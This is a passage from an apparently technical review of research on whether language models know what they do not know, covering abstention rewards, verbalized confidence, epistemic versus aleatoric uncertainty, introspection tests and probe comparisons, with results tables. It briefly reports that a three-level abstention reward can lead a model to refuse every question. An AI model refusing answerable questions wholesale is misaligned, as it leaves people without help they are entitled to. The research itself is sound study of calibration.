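Other methods reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training algorithm samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Abstaining therefore scores higher than answering wrongly, whereas right-or-wrong grading would score them the same and give the model no reason to abstain. Abstention rose during training on some groups of questions and fell on others, so the models were not simply learning to abstain more.

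The three-level reward can also go wrong. It is equivalent to a threshold of 50%, so a model that is right less than half the time at the start of training does better on average by refusing. *KARL* (2026) shows that the model can then end up refusing every question. Once every sampled reply is "I don't know", all the replies score the same and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. *KARL* therefore adjusts the reward to what the model currently knows. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and invented answers. This fits the theory, and it means that a model's caution is partly its developers' choice.

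Training a model to state percentages has a different weakness. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), the percentages cluster around a few values that right and wrong answers share, even after training with rewards like that of Damani and colleagues. The paper's alternative does not sample the confidence as text, so training can correct the number directly. It had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on mathematics and code. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps the stated percentages but first trains the model on examples spread over the whole range, because reinforcement learning cannot favour a confidence level that the model never produces.

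### Recognising ignorance or refusing topics

A model might pass all these tests by learning which topics to sound unsure about. If most of the questions it got wrong in training were about minor saints, it could learn to sound unsure about all saints, including the ones it knows well. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to someone who speaks only English but has a list of how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language. She can estimate the chance of an error just by recognizing which language the friend is speaking.

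They tested for this by replacing the model's answers in the training data with other, incorrect answers while keeping the original grades. A model trained on this data could learn only which questions tend to be answered incorrectly, because the grades no longer matched the answers. It did about as well as the probe but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Much of the skill therefore comes from recognizing those questions, as critics suspect, and the rest depends on the answer itself. The estimates also remained reliable on the social sciences, which were almost absent from the training data.

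In April 2026, An, Lou and colleagues published an unusually clear comparison across datasets in *Purging the Gray Zone*. They suspected that methods like R-Tuning suffer from bad labels, since a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a badly formatted answer as ignorance. Such mistakes should be common among weakly known facts. Their method, GeoDe, therefore trains a probe to predict from a model's internal state whether the model will answer correctly. It then keeps only the quarter of the training questions on which the probe is most certain, and teaches the model to answer or refuse accordingly. All the training questions came from TriviaQA. The scores below, out of 100, combine success in answering known questions and in refusing unknown ones. The first column for each model gives its score when it is merely told to abstain if unsure.

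| Test questions | Llama 3 8B: told to abstain | R-Tuning | GeoDe | Qwen3 8B: told to abstain | R-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 74.4 | 77.1 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 58.7 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ (school science) | 10.4 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

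Removing the doubtful questions helped on every dataset. With Qwen3, GeoDe scored 14 points higher than a simple instruction on the kind of question used in training, but only about 2 points higher on other kinds. Llama 3 gained more, especially in science, where the instruction alone had hardly worked. Much of what these models learned seems tied to the training questions, and how much carries over to other questions depends heavily on the model.

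Reinforcement learning provides the example of transfer that is hardest to explain by topic. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. On SimpleQA's factual questions, its calibration error matched those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. Learning which mathematical topics are difficult would not help with these questions. Low calibration error is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a small model that gets most of SimpleQA wrong can achieve it by stating low confidence on everything. The AUC of 0.68 that Damani and colleagues report outside HotpotQA is better evidence, since uniform caution would leave it at 0.5. Their model still gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

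A trained estimate that carries over to new subjects may not be specific to the knowledge of the model that makes it. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, a trained Mistral model was better than LLaMA-2 at predicting which of LLaMA-2's answers were right. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this kind of outside judgement in *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*. They train a small separate network to grade a large model's knowledge from the questions it is given, its answers and its word probabilities, without training the large model.

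## The view that scoring predictions cannot reveal how much a model does not know

Ruth and Omar both forecast a 50% chance that a coin will land heads on its next toss. Ruth has tossed this coin ten thousand times and knows that it is fair. Omar has never seen it and thinks every possible bias is equally likely. Ruth's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, because it comes from the toss itself and studying the coin further would not reduce it. Omar's is partly epistemic, because he could learn the bias from a few hundred tosses. If the coin were biased, he would then make better forecasts than 50%.

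A language model may spread its probability over hundreds of answers because a user asked it to name any Nobel laureate, which puts it in Ruth's position, or because it never learned the birthday a user asked for, which puts it in Omar's.

### Why single outcomes are not enough

The logarithmic loss used in next-token training is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards an honest 50%. But Ruth and Omar get the same loss of 0.69 whichever way the coin lands, so the loss does not reveal the difference between them. An obvious remedy is to have each forecaster report a distribution over the coin's possible biases. Ruth would report a spike at one half, and Omar a flat line. This works only if some loss would make honest reporting the best strategy for both of them.

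Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that none would. The reason is visible in the expected loss. If the bias were *b*, a report *R* would have an expected loss of *b* × L(*R*, heads) + (1 − *b*) × L(*R*, tails). A forecaster who is unsure of *b* averages this over her beliefs, which puts the average of *b* in its place:

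expected loss of *R* = *p* × L(*R*, heads) + (1 − *p*) × L(*R*, tails)

Here *p* is the average bias according to the forecaster, which is one half for both Ruth and Omar. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss for Ruth as for Omar. A loss that made the spike strictly the best report for Ruth would make it the best for Omar too.

This argument assumes only that the learner sees one outcome per input and that the expected losses are finite. The formal theorem of Bengs and colleagues is stronger. A loss is weakly proper if dishonest reports can tie with the honest one but never beat it, and the theorem rules out even weakly proper losses under either of two conditions. The first is that the loss is almost continuous and is lower exactly when the report's average gives the actual outcome a higher probability. The second is that the loss sometimes favours a report whose average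 gives that outcome a lower probability, with a further restriction on how the loss treats the other outcomes. As worded, the theorem is too strong for a coin, because squared error applied to the average of the report meets the first condition and is weakly proper. But squared error gives the spike and the flat line the same loss, so Omar still has no reason to prefer the honest report. The paper's final conclusion, that there seems to be no *strictly* proper loss of this kind, is safe.

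Developers had already trained networks with losses on such reports, and an earlier paper by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) shows that these losses can reward false certainty. A common choice is to average the ordinary loss over the reported distribution. With the logarithmic loss, Omar's flat line has an average loss of 1 and Ruth's spike has a loss of only 0.69, so Omar does better by pretending to be certain that the coin is fair. A learner that has seen three heads in five tosses does best by reporting certainty that the bias is exactly 0.6, just as it would after three thousand heads in five thousand tosses. Some developers add a penalty that pulls reports back towards the flat line. The reported uncertainty then depends on the strength of the penalty, which acts as a Bayesian prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing any data.

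Bengs and colleagues think this is unavoidable. The coin has a true bias, but no fact about the coin determines how unsure Omar should be, because that depends on what he assumed beforehand.

Methods that train networks on these losses are usually called *evidential deep learning*. They have done well at tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs, but Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, point out that such tasks need only a ranking. A network can correctly rank one image as less familiar than another even if the amounts of uncertainty it reports are meaningless. Jürgens and colleagues find that these amounts do not faithfully represent epistemic uncertainty. A good ranking would still be useful for marking the boundary of a model's knowledge.

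The result also does not undermine the earlier case for calibration. The local loss argument and the rewards for stated confidence concern the probability that an answer is right, and Ruth and Omar agree on that probability. If a question has only one right answer, such as someone's birthday, a model that recognises this can treat any spread in its probabilities as ignorance. The difficulty arises when many answers would be acceptable, as is usual in running text.

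### Two tosses of the same coin

The strongest reply to Bengs and colleagues is to score predictions about more than one outcome at a time. Ruth and Omar make the same prediction for one toss but different predictions for two tosses together.

| Result of two tosses | Ruth's probability | Omar's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 1/6 |
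| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Omar's 1/3 is the average of *b*² over all biases. If the first toss lands heads, he suspects a bias towards heads and raises his probability of heads on the next toss to 2/3, while Ruth stays at 1/2. Their ordinary logarithmic losses on a pair of tosses therefore differ. If the coin is fair, as Ruth believes, her average loss is 1.386 and Omar's is 1.445. If somebody picks coins at random from a box in which every bias is equally common, as Omar assumes, his average loss falls to 1.330 and Ruth's remains 1.386.

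Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They collect two independent answers to every question and train a model to predict both, letting it see one answer while it predicts the other. A student who knows the material gains nothing by peeking at a neighbour's paper, so the amount a model gains from peeking measures what it did not know. For an answer *y*, they compute

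variance = *p*(*y*) × [*p*(*y* | a first answer of *y*) − *p*(*y*)]

For Ruth this is zero. For Omar it is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2), or 1/12, which is the variance of a bias equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, this quantity equals the squared gap between the model's probability and the true one, averaged over the questions the model does not tell apart. They make no assumption about what the true probabilities look like.

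A related ratio, *p*(*y*) divided by *p*(*y* | a first answer of *y*), helps distinguish real variation in answers from a model's lack of knowledge. Suppose people asked to name a Nobel laureate choose evenly among 500. A model that has learned this gives each name a probability of 1/500, and seeing one person's reply doesn't change its prediction of the next person's, so the ratio is 1. A model that has never learned a person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, but after seeing one reliable answer it gives that date a probability near 1, so the ratio is about 0.003. For a model calibrated on pairs of answers, the share of its answers that the real source would never give is at most 1 minus the average ratio.

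Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. Some photographs are ambiguous, so people disagree about them, while others are clear to people but hard for the network. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual squared error. In the harder version of the test, the researchers scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra classes.

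| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks, using their disagreement | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Training on pairs (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks' error nearly tripled on the harder pictures, but their disagreement did not increase because they made similar mistakes.

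In a language test, Johnson and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each training answer stated a randomly chosen fact about the digit, such as its spelling or whether it is even. The model's rate of false statements mostly stayed within the theoretical limit, and filtering by the ratio removed them at least as well as filtering by probability or by agreement between samples. But the ratio, which cannot exceed 1 in a calibrated model, occasionally reached 10,000, usually after the model gave a garbled first answer. Calibrating a model over pairs of whole sentences is much harder than calibrating it over pairs of coin tosses.

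### From pairs to larger groups

Predictions about pairs of flips reveal only the average and variance of a forecaster's beliefs about the coin's bias. Suppose Nadia is sure that the bias is either 21.13% or 78.87% (one half minus or plus 1/√12) and thinks the two equally likely. Like Omar, she gives two heads a probability of 1/3, so pairs do not distinguish them. Groups of three do not either. Omar and Nadia first disagree about four heads in a row, to which he gives a probability of 20.0% and she gives 19.4%.

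Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) develop the general theory in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Their example is a model that gives many X-ray scans a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the answers are evenly split between yes and no in both cases. With two opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

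A predictor of the kind they have in mind reports a distribution over probabilities. It is *higher-order calibrated* if this distribution matches the true probabilities among all the inputs that receive the same report. One can then split its uncertainty, using *entropy*, a measure of spread that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty:

entropy of the average = average entropy + remainder

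The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the rest of the total is the epistemic part. Ruth's 1 bit is all aleatoric. Omar's is 0.72 bits aleatoric and 0.28 bits epistemic. The model that cannot sort the clear X-rays has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that under higher-order calibration, the aleatoric part equals the true average entropy over the inputs that the model treats alike, whatever the true probabilities are.

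With *k* independent labels per input, one can check an approximate version whose extra error is at most the number of possible labels divided by 2√*k*. For a yes-or-no question with 100 labels, this bound is 0.1. Two labels per input are enough if one measures spread by 4*p*(1 − *p*) instead of entropy, because that formula is quadratic in *p*. On the same collection of labelled photographs, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as the number of labels rose, with a clear gain beyond two. The photographs with the largest epistemic share showed objects that people recognised easily but that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles.

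The method needs repeated labels for the same case, which are impossible to get for events that happen only once, such as a patient's recovery from an illness. The number of examples needed also grows with the number of possible labels raised to the power *k*, which makes the method infeasible for free text. Finally, the guarantee does not apply to any single scan. A model that lumps clear and ambiguous scans together learns what proportion are ambiguous, but not which ones.

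### Whether ordinary text contains such pairs

A web page can contain several outcomes from one source, even though nobody labels pages in pairs. The loss on a page that records "heads, heads" is −ln *p*(heads) − ln *p*(heads | heads), which is the loss on the pair. If a model trains on many such pages, each about a different coin from Omar's box, its loss is lowest if it gives heads a probability of 2/3 after one head and, in general, (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses. A Bayesian who began with Omar's beliefs would make the same forecasts, which is why some researchers describe sequence models as implicit Bayesian learners. Bruno de Finetti proved that if the order of the tosses makes no difference to the forecasts, forecasts of ever longer runs completely determine the beliefs about the coin's bias. A prior is still needed, as Bengs and colleagues argue, but here the mixture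 of coins in the training text supplies it.

Most text is harder to use than a record of coin tosses because its repetitions are not independent. A novelist may pick any of a hundred names for a character, but once "Anna" has appeared, it is likely to recur. A model that gives "Anna" 1% at first and 99% later has a ratio of about 0.01, the same ratio that missing knowledge would produce, although there was no fact to know about the first choice. Separate pages about Einstein are closer to independent answers, but training usually scores each page by itself. A fact that appears only once in the training text, as many do near the knowledge boundary, has no second mention to form a pair, so a model would have to generalize from better documented cases.

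Whether models distinguish a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) from unpredictability in the text itself (aleatoric uncertainty) is an empirical question. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has a factual continuation, while "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied the question in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* by using a large model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model is unsure of the next token and a much larger one is almost certain, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both are unsure, they count it as roughly aleatoric.

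Researchers trained probes on the internal states of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to predict which tokens a model with 65 billion would be certain about. On Wikipedia articles written after both models' training, the probes reached an AUC above 0.9. On other material, such as computer code, they reached an AUC above 0.8. A probe could have succeeded just by detecting how unsure the small model was, so the researchers also compared tokens on which it was about equally unsure, and they balanced the preceding token across the two groups. The small model's internal states therefore contain information beyond the overall spread of its predictions. This is compatible with the impossibility result, which says that single outcomes give a learner no reason to *report* epistemic uncertainty. The result doesn't rule out the learner's internal states containing information about that uncertainty.

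The labels are imperfect because the large model also lacks knowledge of many things, and the labels treat the resulting uncertainty as chance. The highest scores also come from an easier version of the task that leaves out intermediate cases. Many of the tokens on which only the large model was certain were dates, names and technical terms, so a probe could label many tokens correctly by recognising, for example, that a date comes next.

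A second test by Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues closely resembles peeking and needs no probe or training on pairs. They give the small model a passage, one of its own candidate continuations, and then the same passage again. If the model was missing a fact, it should tend to repeat the continuation it has just seen. If many continuations were acceptable, it should still spread its probability across them. The test predicted the large model's certainty better than chance. But the problem with "Anna" applies here too, because models often repeat earlier text whatever the reason for their uncertainty.

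### Asking models where their uncertainty comes from

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models directly with UA-Bench, a set of over 3,500 questions. A model must either answer, label the question itself uncertain, or label the answer beyond its own abilities. The distinction between the two labels is useful because a model should ask the user to clarify an uncertain question but look something up when the answer is beyond its abilities. One uncertain question asks for two chocolate makers' total output but gives only their relative speeds. A sound but very hard question asks which phrase an editor removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008.

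The scores below, out of 100, combine the share of relevant cases that a model labelled correctly with how often it was right when it applied that label. For "own limits", the relevant cases are the sound questions that the model did not answer correctly.

| Model | Facts: faulty question | Facts: own limits | Reasoning: faulty question | Reasoning: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
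| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |

A program that always labeled the question faulty would score 66.7 for faulty questions and 0 for its own limits. Qwen3-8B did little better on facts. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored clearly higher on both, so some models can distinguish faulty questions from their own limits to a useful degree. All 18 models tested predate the leading models of late 2026.

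The thinking version of Qwen3-235B never correctly attributed a failure on the reasoning problems to its own limits, although the instruct version usually did. Ren and colleagues suspect that training on solvable problems leads models to expect a solution, so when they don't find one, they attribute the failure to the question. A model can also score low on "own limits" because it gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

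UA-Bench tests something slightly different from the distinction between Ruth and Omar. "Will this fair coin land heads?" is a clear question with an uncertain answer, whereas the chocolate problem is uncertain because its author left something out. The faulty and sound questions also come from different collections. The sound mathematics problems are all Olympiad level, while the faulty ones are altered versions of mostly easier problems, so a model could earn part of its score by using a question's style and difficulty as cues.

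Ren and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems to make them either unsolvable or extremely hard, then trained two small Qwen models by rewarding them for right answers and for correctly naming the source of the difficulty. The researchers could label the source because they had built each problem, so the labels contain information that single outcomes lack. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the average of the two scores rose from 33.0 to 63.5 on reasoning and from 48.2 to 62.7 on facts, with no loss of accuracy. A program that always abstained and chose its label by coin toss would average 50.

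## The view that models judge the question and not themselves

Someone who has never used DeepSeek-V3 can guess that it will get Einstein's birthday right and Adam Kalai's wrong, because Einstein is far more famous. Sceptics think a language model's confidence rests on the same kind of judgement, falling when the model detects that a question is obscure or of a type often answered wrongly. A developer could still use this confidence to decide when the model should abstain, but it would be an estimate of how hard the question is, which any well-read observer could make. Psychologists have a similar dispute about animals that decline difficult trials.

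If a model's confidence is about the model itself, that confidence should draw on information an outside observer lacks. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who can know she is hungry without having to watch her own behaviour, as her friends would.

Researchers disagree about whether self-knowledge requires privileged access. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require only that a model's report be accurate and partly caused by the internal state it describes. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 whether its temperature (the randomness of its replies) was high or low. At a low setting, it answered correctly, citing the consistency of its recent replies. They count this as a minimal case of introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection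 in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that anyone could read the same replies and reach the same conclusion. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could carry out using the same amount of computation. In their experiments, models estimated their own temperature no better than they estimated that of other models.

The stricter definition is more useful here because it suggests a test, which is to compare how well a model predicts its own errors with how well another system predicts the same errors.

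### Predicting errors from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They used a text encoder to turn each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The encoder had only 22.7 million parameters, too few to have learned many facts. They then trained a classifier on these numbers to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, without giving it any of Llama's answers or internal states. Across six datasets, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.67 to 0.83.

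Several clues can help predict whether a model's answer will be marked correct. If Llama is better at science than at history, the subject of a question is one such clue. A question with two options gives Llama at least an even chance of guessing correctly. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so any other correct answer counts as an error.

Seo and colleagues then trained probes on Llama's internal states, recorded just before it answered. They also regrouped the questions so training and test questions came from different subjects, which makes the subject a much less useful clue.

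| Test questions | AUC, text encoder | AUC, probe on Llama's states |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short factual answers) | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Explain (long factual answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the original ParaRel questions, an encoder with no access to Llama did nearly as well as the probe of Llama's states. On new subjects both scores fell, but the probe's lead doubled, so Llama's states contain information the encoder did not capture. On Explain, however, the probe's lead halved.

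Seo and colleagues attribute the probe's lead to self-awareness. But a model with 8 billion parameters also extracts much more information from a question than a small encoder does. For example, it may represent that a saint is obscure, which is still information about the question. A stronger test would compare the probe with an outside predictor trained on as much text as the model.

### Other language models as observers

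In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each to predict its own and the other's success on MMLU, using several thousand graded answers. In one version the predictor received only the question, and in the other it also received the answer.

| Predictor | Model whose success it predicts | AUC, question only | AUC, question and answer |
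|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, whereas useful privileged access should have made each model the better predictor of its own success. Qwen's lead was largest when it was given Llama's answers, probably because it can answer more questions correctly and can identify Llama's mistakes.

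Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy instead of AUC. From the question alone, Llama correctly predicted whether it would answer correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted whether Llama would 78.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would do just as well. The AUC values are more informative and support the same conclusion.

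The pattern also appeared without any training. Among five smaller models, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, and it predicted each of the other four better than it predicted itself. Xiao and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models and another only on its own graded answers. The first copy predicted Qwen3-8B's success better, with an AUC of 0.867 against 0.835, though it had eight times as many training examples. They conclude that estimating correctness is a skill that models share and learn from records of past performance. The results show that an outsider can predict a model's success as well overall as the model itself can, but the model's internal states may still contain private information, since an outsider that judges questions better could make up for not having it.

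In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested models' knowledge of grammar, which researchers can measure directly. Given two sentences that differ in only one grammatical feature, a model that has learned the rule gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Song and colleagues compared these probabilities with the model's answers to questions such as which sentence was better English. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

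If a model has access to its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. The 21 models included versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. One model's replies matched another's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, but a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity predicted. Even within one model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although both usually identified the grammatical sentence. The result was the same when models chose between two possible next words, including in random strings of words, where there was no right answer to agree on.

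This is good evidence that a model's statements about language do not draw on the probabilities it uses to produce language, but it is less direct evidence about factual knowledge. Nobody had trained these models to report on themselves, and Song and colleagues accept that larger closed models might do better.

### Training a model to predict itself

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models about their own hypothetical answers. One question was what the second character of a model's output would be if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

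On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama's accuracy at predicting GPT-4o was 36.6%. Greater general ability cannot explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. A lack of examples cannot explain them either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

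Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They suggest that when the model is asked for the second character of its answer, it internally computes the answer and then identifies that character.

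This would also explain the ability's limits. Models could not predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would influence their answers. Llama predicted this correctly about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly about Llama 76.5% of the time. Before the special training, GPT-4o scored 32.6% on self-prediction, little better than always guessing the most common answer, and the training did not improve most other kinds of self-knowledge. Song and colleagues add that the experiment did not control for how similar the models were. A model's guess about what a text predictor would write may fit that model best because no other model is as similar to it.

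Even a perfect score on this test would not show that a model can recognise its ignorance. DeepSeek-V3 might predict that it would answer "3 July" and still have no sign that the date was wrong. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that whether an answer is true depends on facts outside the model.

Later experiments on self-prediction have had mixed results:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself.
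- *Strangers to Themselves* gave models a record of their own past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from the same records, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Reasoning models may have gained from seeing their own working, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, also had an advantage.

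### Why shared ignorance hides a private signal

Comparisons between models are hard to interpret because models tend to lack the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues asked five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia in both Arabic and English. Each model lacked between 67% and 93% of the facts in each language.

Aijaz and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of facts by dividing the number of facts in both sets by the number in at least one. Between models from different families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. A list of one model's unknown facts could therefore be used in place of another's. Between 76% and 99% of the facts on such a list were also unknown to the second model, which is 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the second model knew nothing.

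The paper's title, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, describes these raw figures, but much of the contrast comes from the sizes of the sets. Suppose two models each know a random 10% of the facts. Then 81% of the facts will be unknown to both and 99% unknown to at least one, so their unknown sets overlap at 0.82. Their known sets overlap at only 0.05, because 1% of the facts are known to both and 19% to at least one. Compared with chance levels calculated this way, the real overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times as large for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times as large for known ones. So models share much of their knowledge as well as their ignorance.

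Overlap in what models know gives an outside observer a good substitute for information about a particular model. Suppose models A and B each answer half of a set of questions correctly, and they are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. Suppose B also has a perfect internal marker of its own knowledge but no information about A. Using B's marker to predict A's success would give an AUC of 0.8. A weak private signal in A would be hard to detect when a predictor with no information about A is already this accurate.

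The probes in the survey leave this possibility open. Before a model generated any text, the probes separated facts it knew from facts it never got right, with an AUC of 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length and subject popularity each reached an AUC of at most 0.60, so the probes detected more than these two features. But Aijaz and colleagues did not test whether a probe on one model's states could predict another model's knowledge equally well.

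### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made this comparison with three models of similar size (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). They used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained probes on its internal states at the end of a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained other probes to predict the same model's success from the states of the other two models and of an 8-billion-parameter text encoder.

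On the full test sets, a model's own states gave little or no advantage in predicting its success. Gemma was the only model whose own states predicted its success on factual questions better than every outside source. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success, which suggests that they simply contain more information about the questions.

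The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested their existing probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions, the model's own states now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Ashuach and colleagues describe the gain as about 5%, meaning that using a model's own states closed about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUC. The gain in AUC itself was smaller. The table shows a repeat of the analysis with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, added as both a subject and an outside observer.

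| Model | AUC gain, Mintaka | AUC gain, TriviaQA | AUC gain, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 |

With this stronger observer, all the gains on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were still statistically significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's was. These figures are averages over each model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. The best single layers gave larger gains, up to 0.081.

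For the three smaller models, the reported gains imply that probes on a model's own states reached an average AUC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The states therefore contain some private information, but it would hardly help anyone tell which of two disagreeing models was right. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found that the P(IK) of two models differed only slightly on trivia that only one of them could answer.

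The private signal appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through each model and then grew. This pattern would make sense if the signal came from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact from memory, since another model's states would not show whether that attempt had succeeded. Much of what the probes detected was more general. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance. Features that respond to familiar names could produce this result.

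A model's own states gave no advantage on mathematics, even where the models disagreed. Other models' states were better at most layers on GSM1K. Ashuach and colleagues think that the difficulty of a problem depends on its structure, which every model can detect. The timing of the measurement may also matter, because the states were measured at the end of the question, before the models wrote their working. That working could run to 2,048 tokens, and the earlier states may not reflect a mistake that arises halfway through it.

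### What a fair test requires

Testing only on disagreements removes the outside observer's advantage but puts that observer at a disadvantage. The probe on B's states has learned that A usually succeeds when B does. Where the two models disagree, the opposite is true, so a perfect marker of B's success would have an AUC of 0 as a predictor of A's. Some of the lead for A's own states may therefore come from B's states being misleading. This would still be evidence of private information, because B's states can mislead in this way only if they reflect B's particular knowledge, but it makes the size of the lead hard to interpret.

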